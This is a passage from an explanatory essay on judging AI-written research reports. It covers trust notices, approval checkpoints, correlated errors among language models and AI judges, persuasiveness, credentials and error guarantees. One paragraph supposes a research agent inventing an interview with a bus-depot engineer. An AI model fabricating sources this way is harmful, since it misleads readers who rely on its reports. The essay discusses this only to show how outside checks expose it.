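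Li and Aral told one group of participants that Google's system had been trained to support its answers with high-quality web results, and that this training significantly reduced invention and error. The notice also listed some limitations. On average it had no effect on trust, either because people ignored it or because the limitations cancelled out the reassurance, but it did raise trust among people who said they had never used generative AI. The notice described the system in general, and a statement about the particular report might be more convincing.

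A human approval can take just as little effort. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoSLR, an AI system for literature reviews that won't continue until the user has approved the search strategy, chosen the papers and approved the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking."

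| Rating | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 or 2) | 19 | 30% |
| Neutral (3) | 22 | 35% |
| High (4 or 5) | 22 | 35% |

About a third of users therefore reported high trust in unchecked output from a system that had just required them to stop and approve its work. People who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust it more, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

The survey can't show that anyone would skip the checks. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the compulsory ones, which would make a high rating sensible. Islam and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of the summaries, so high trust may have been deserved. The participants were mainly students and researchers in software engineering who responded to an invitation. Even with a random sample of 63, the true share could be between about 24% and 47%.

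The design of the checkpoints is more worrying than the survey result. A user can pass each one with a single confirmation, so "a researcher approved every stage" may mean an afternoon of careful reading or three clicks. Islam and colleagues suggest making users open a cited source or confirm particular claims before approving the most important stages. This would add work mainly for users who hadn't read the material, since those who had would already know whether the claims were right.

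### When two models agree

A careful reader might give the question to a second agent to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Agreement should reassure the reader less if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were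 wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Using random guessing as the baseline inflates the figures for shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well. Mistakes in the answer key inflate them too. If the official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the test will count it as a shared error. This may partly explain why more accurate models seem to share more errors, since they make fewer real errors and the answer key's mistakes make up more of their total.

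An invented example shows how much correlated errors weaken agreement as evidence. Two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on a third of those. If their errors are correlated, both might be wrong on 12% and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
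|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

Agreement still cuts the chance of error from 20% to 9%. But a reader who assumed independence would expect 2%, less than a quarter of the actual chance.

More recent measurements point the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula used earlier for clustered errors, three such forecasts are worth

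3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, however, and some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

AI models can agree on a wrong answer, and asking each model several times doesn't solve this problem. In a small exploratory test of 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The paper warns that agreement across model families is not itself evidence of correctness. That slightly overstates the point, since even strongly correlated models can correct some of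 each other's mistakes. Still, readers shouldn't treat a second AI report as an independent expert's opinion.

None of these tests involved long reports. A report can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two reports are less likely to make the same unusual false claim by chance. But both agents may have relied on the same page.

Correlated errors also affect automated judges, because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A note that "an AI fact-checker approved this report" therefore deserves less weight if the same company made the model that wrote the report and the model that checked it.

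### Being convinced

Even a reader who ignores the references may trust a report because its argument is convincing. AI systems can write convincing arguments too. Li and Aral cite earlier studies in which political messages written by AI were as persuasive as those written by people.

When an author is more persuasive, a reader's conviction can be weaker evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary author convinces a reader with 70% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. A sound argument is then 3.5 times as likely to convince the reader as an unsound one, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. A much more persuasive author might convince the same reader with 95% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

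A research agent isn't usually trying to persuade anyone, and an AI system may persuade people partly by giving them more true and relevant facts. Being convinced by a report is better evidence that it is right when the reader can identify the premise that convinced them and check it. A councillor convinced by "boardings on six routes rose by 23%" can look up that figure in the town's evaluation, but has nothing to look up if the report merely seemed authoritative.

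### Credentials and famous names

Human reports have their own signs, and some of them pass Spence's test. A doctorate in transport economics, for example, takes years and is easier for someone with a talent for the subject. AI may have made some of the coursework easier, but earning the degree still takes a lot of work.

A credential is evidence about the author, though, not about how carefully the author wrote this report. Spence points out that the same characteristic can be informative for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability and not on another. A credential seems to be uninformative about how accurately someone copies figures, since highly experienced reviewers extracted data no more accurately than beginners.

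A firm's name on a report reassures readers only to the extent that bad reports lose the firm business. Spence jokes at the start of his paper that if readers expect him to keep publishing essays, they can suppose he has a reason to describe this one accurately. A consultancy that hopes to sell its next report has the same reason to be accurate, because it has a reputation to lose.

Still, a firm puts the same name on its careful reports and its careless ones. The name can help a client choose between firms, but it can't show which of one firm's reports are careful. KPMG's name, for example, was on the report with the garbled citations. The name of a well-known AI product has the same limitation, because it appears on every report the product generates.

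### What still costs a careless author more

A sign of thoroughness stays informative if authors who did bad work either struggle to fake it or face serious consequences later, when somebody finds the errors.

An author could guarantee a report by promising $500 for every major error that readers find. Suppose a careful report has 2 major errors, a careless one has 20, and readers find half the errors in each. The guarantee costs the careful author $500 and the careless one $5,000. If clients will pay $2,000 more for a guaranteed report, only the careful author gains by offering the guarantee.

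But if readers find only one error in twenty, the expected costs fall to $50 and $500. Both authors will then offer the guarantee, and clients will learn nothing from it. A guarantee therefore works only if readers look for errors and someone other than the author decides what counts as one. It should also cover omissions, for example with a payment for each relevant study the report missed. Otherwise, authors could avoid paying by making fewer claims.

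**Claims that an outsider can easily test** also remain hard to fake. An agent can invent an interview with an engineer at Eastmere's bus depot in a second, but if the report gives the engineer's name and number, one phone call will expose the invention. A dated forecast takes longer to test. Anyone can predict that ridership will fall by a tenth if the evening buses stop, but authors who don't understand why ridership rose will be wrong more often. One forecast proves little, so forecasts mainly help readers judge authors who have made many.

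The councillors can create a sign of thoroughness that is hard to fake by waiting until the report is finished to choose which claims to check. An author who doesn't know the choice in advance has to get nearly all the claims right, not just the ones that will be checked, and no shortcut yet makes that easier for a careless author than for a careful one. The councillors could ask a consultant and the company behind an agent to accept the same terms: the council picks the claims, an outside specialist checks them, and the seller returns part of the fee for each major error.
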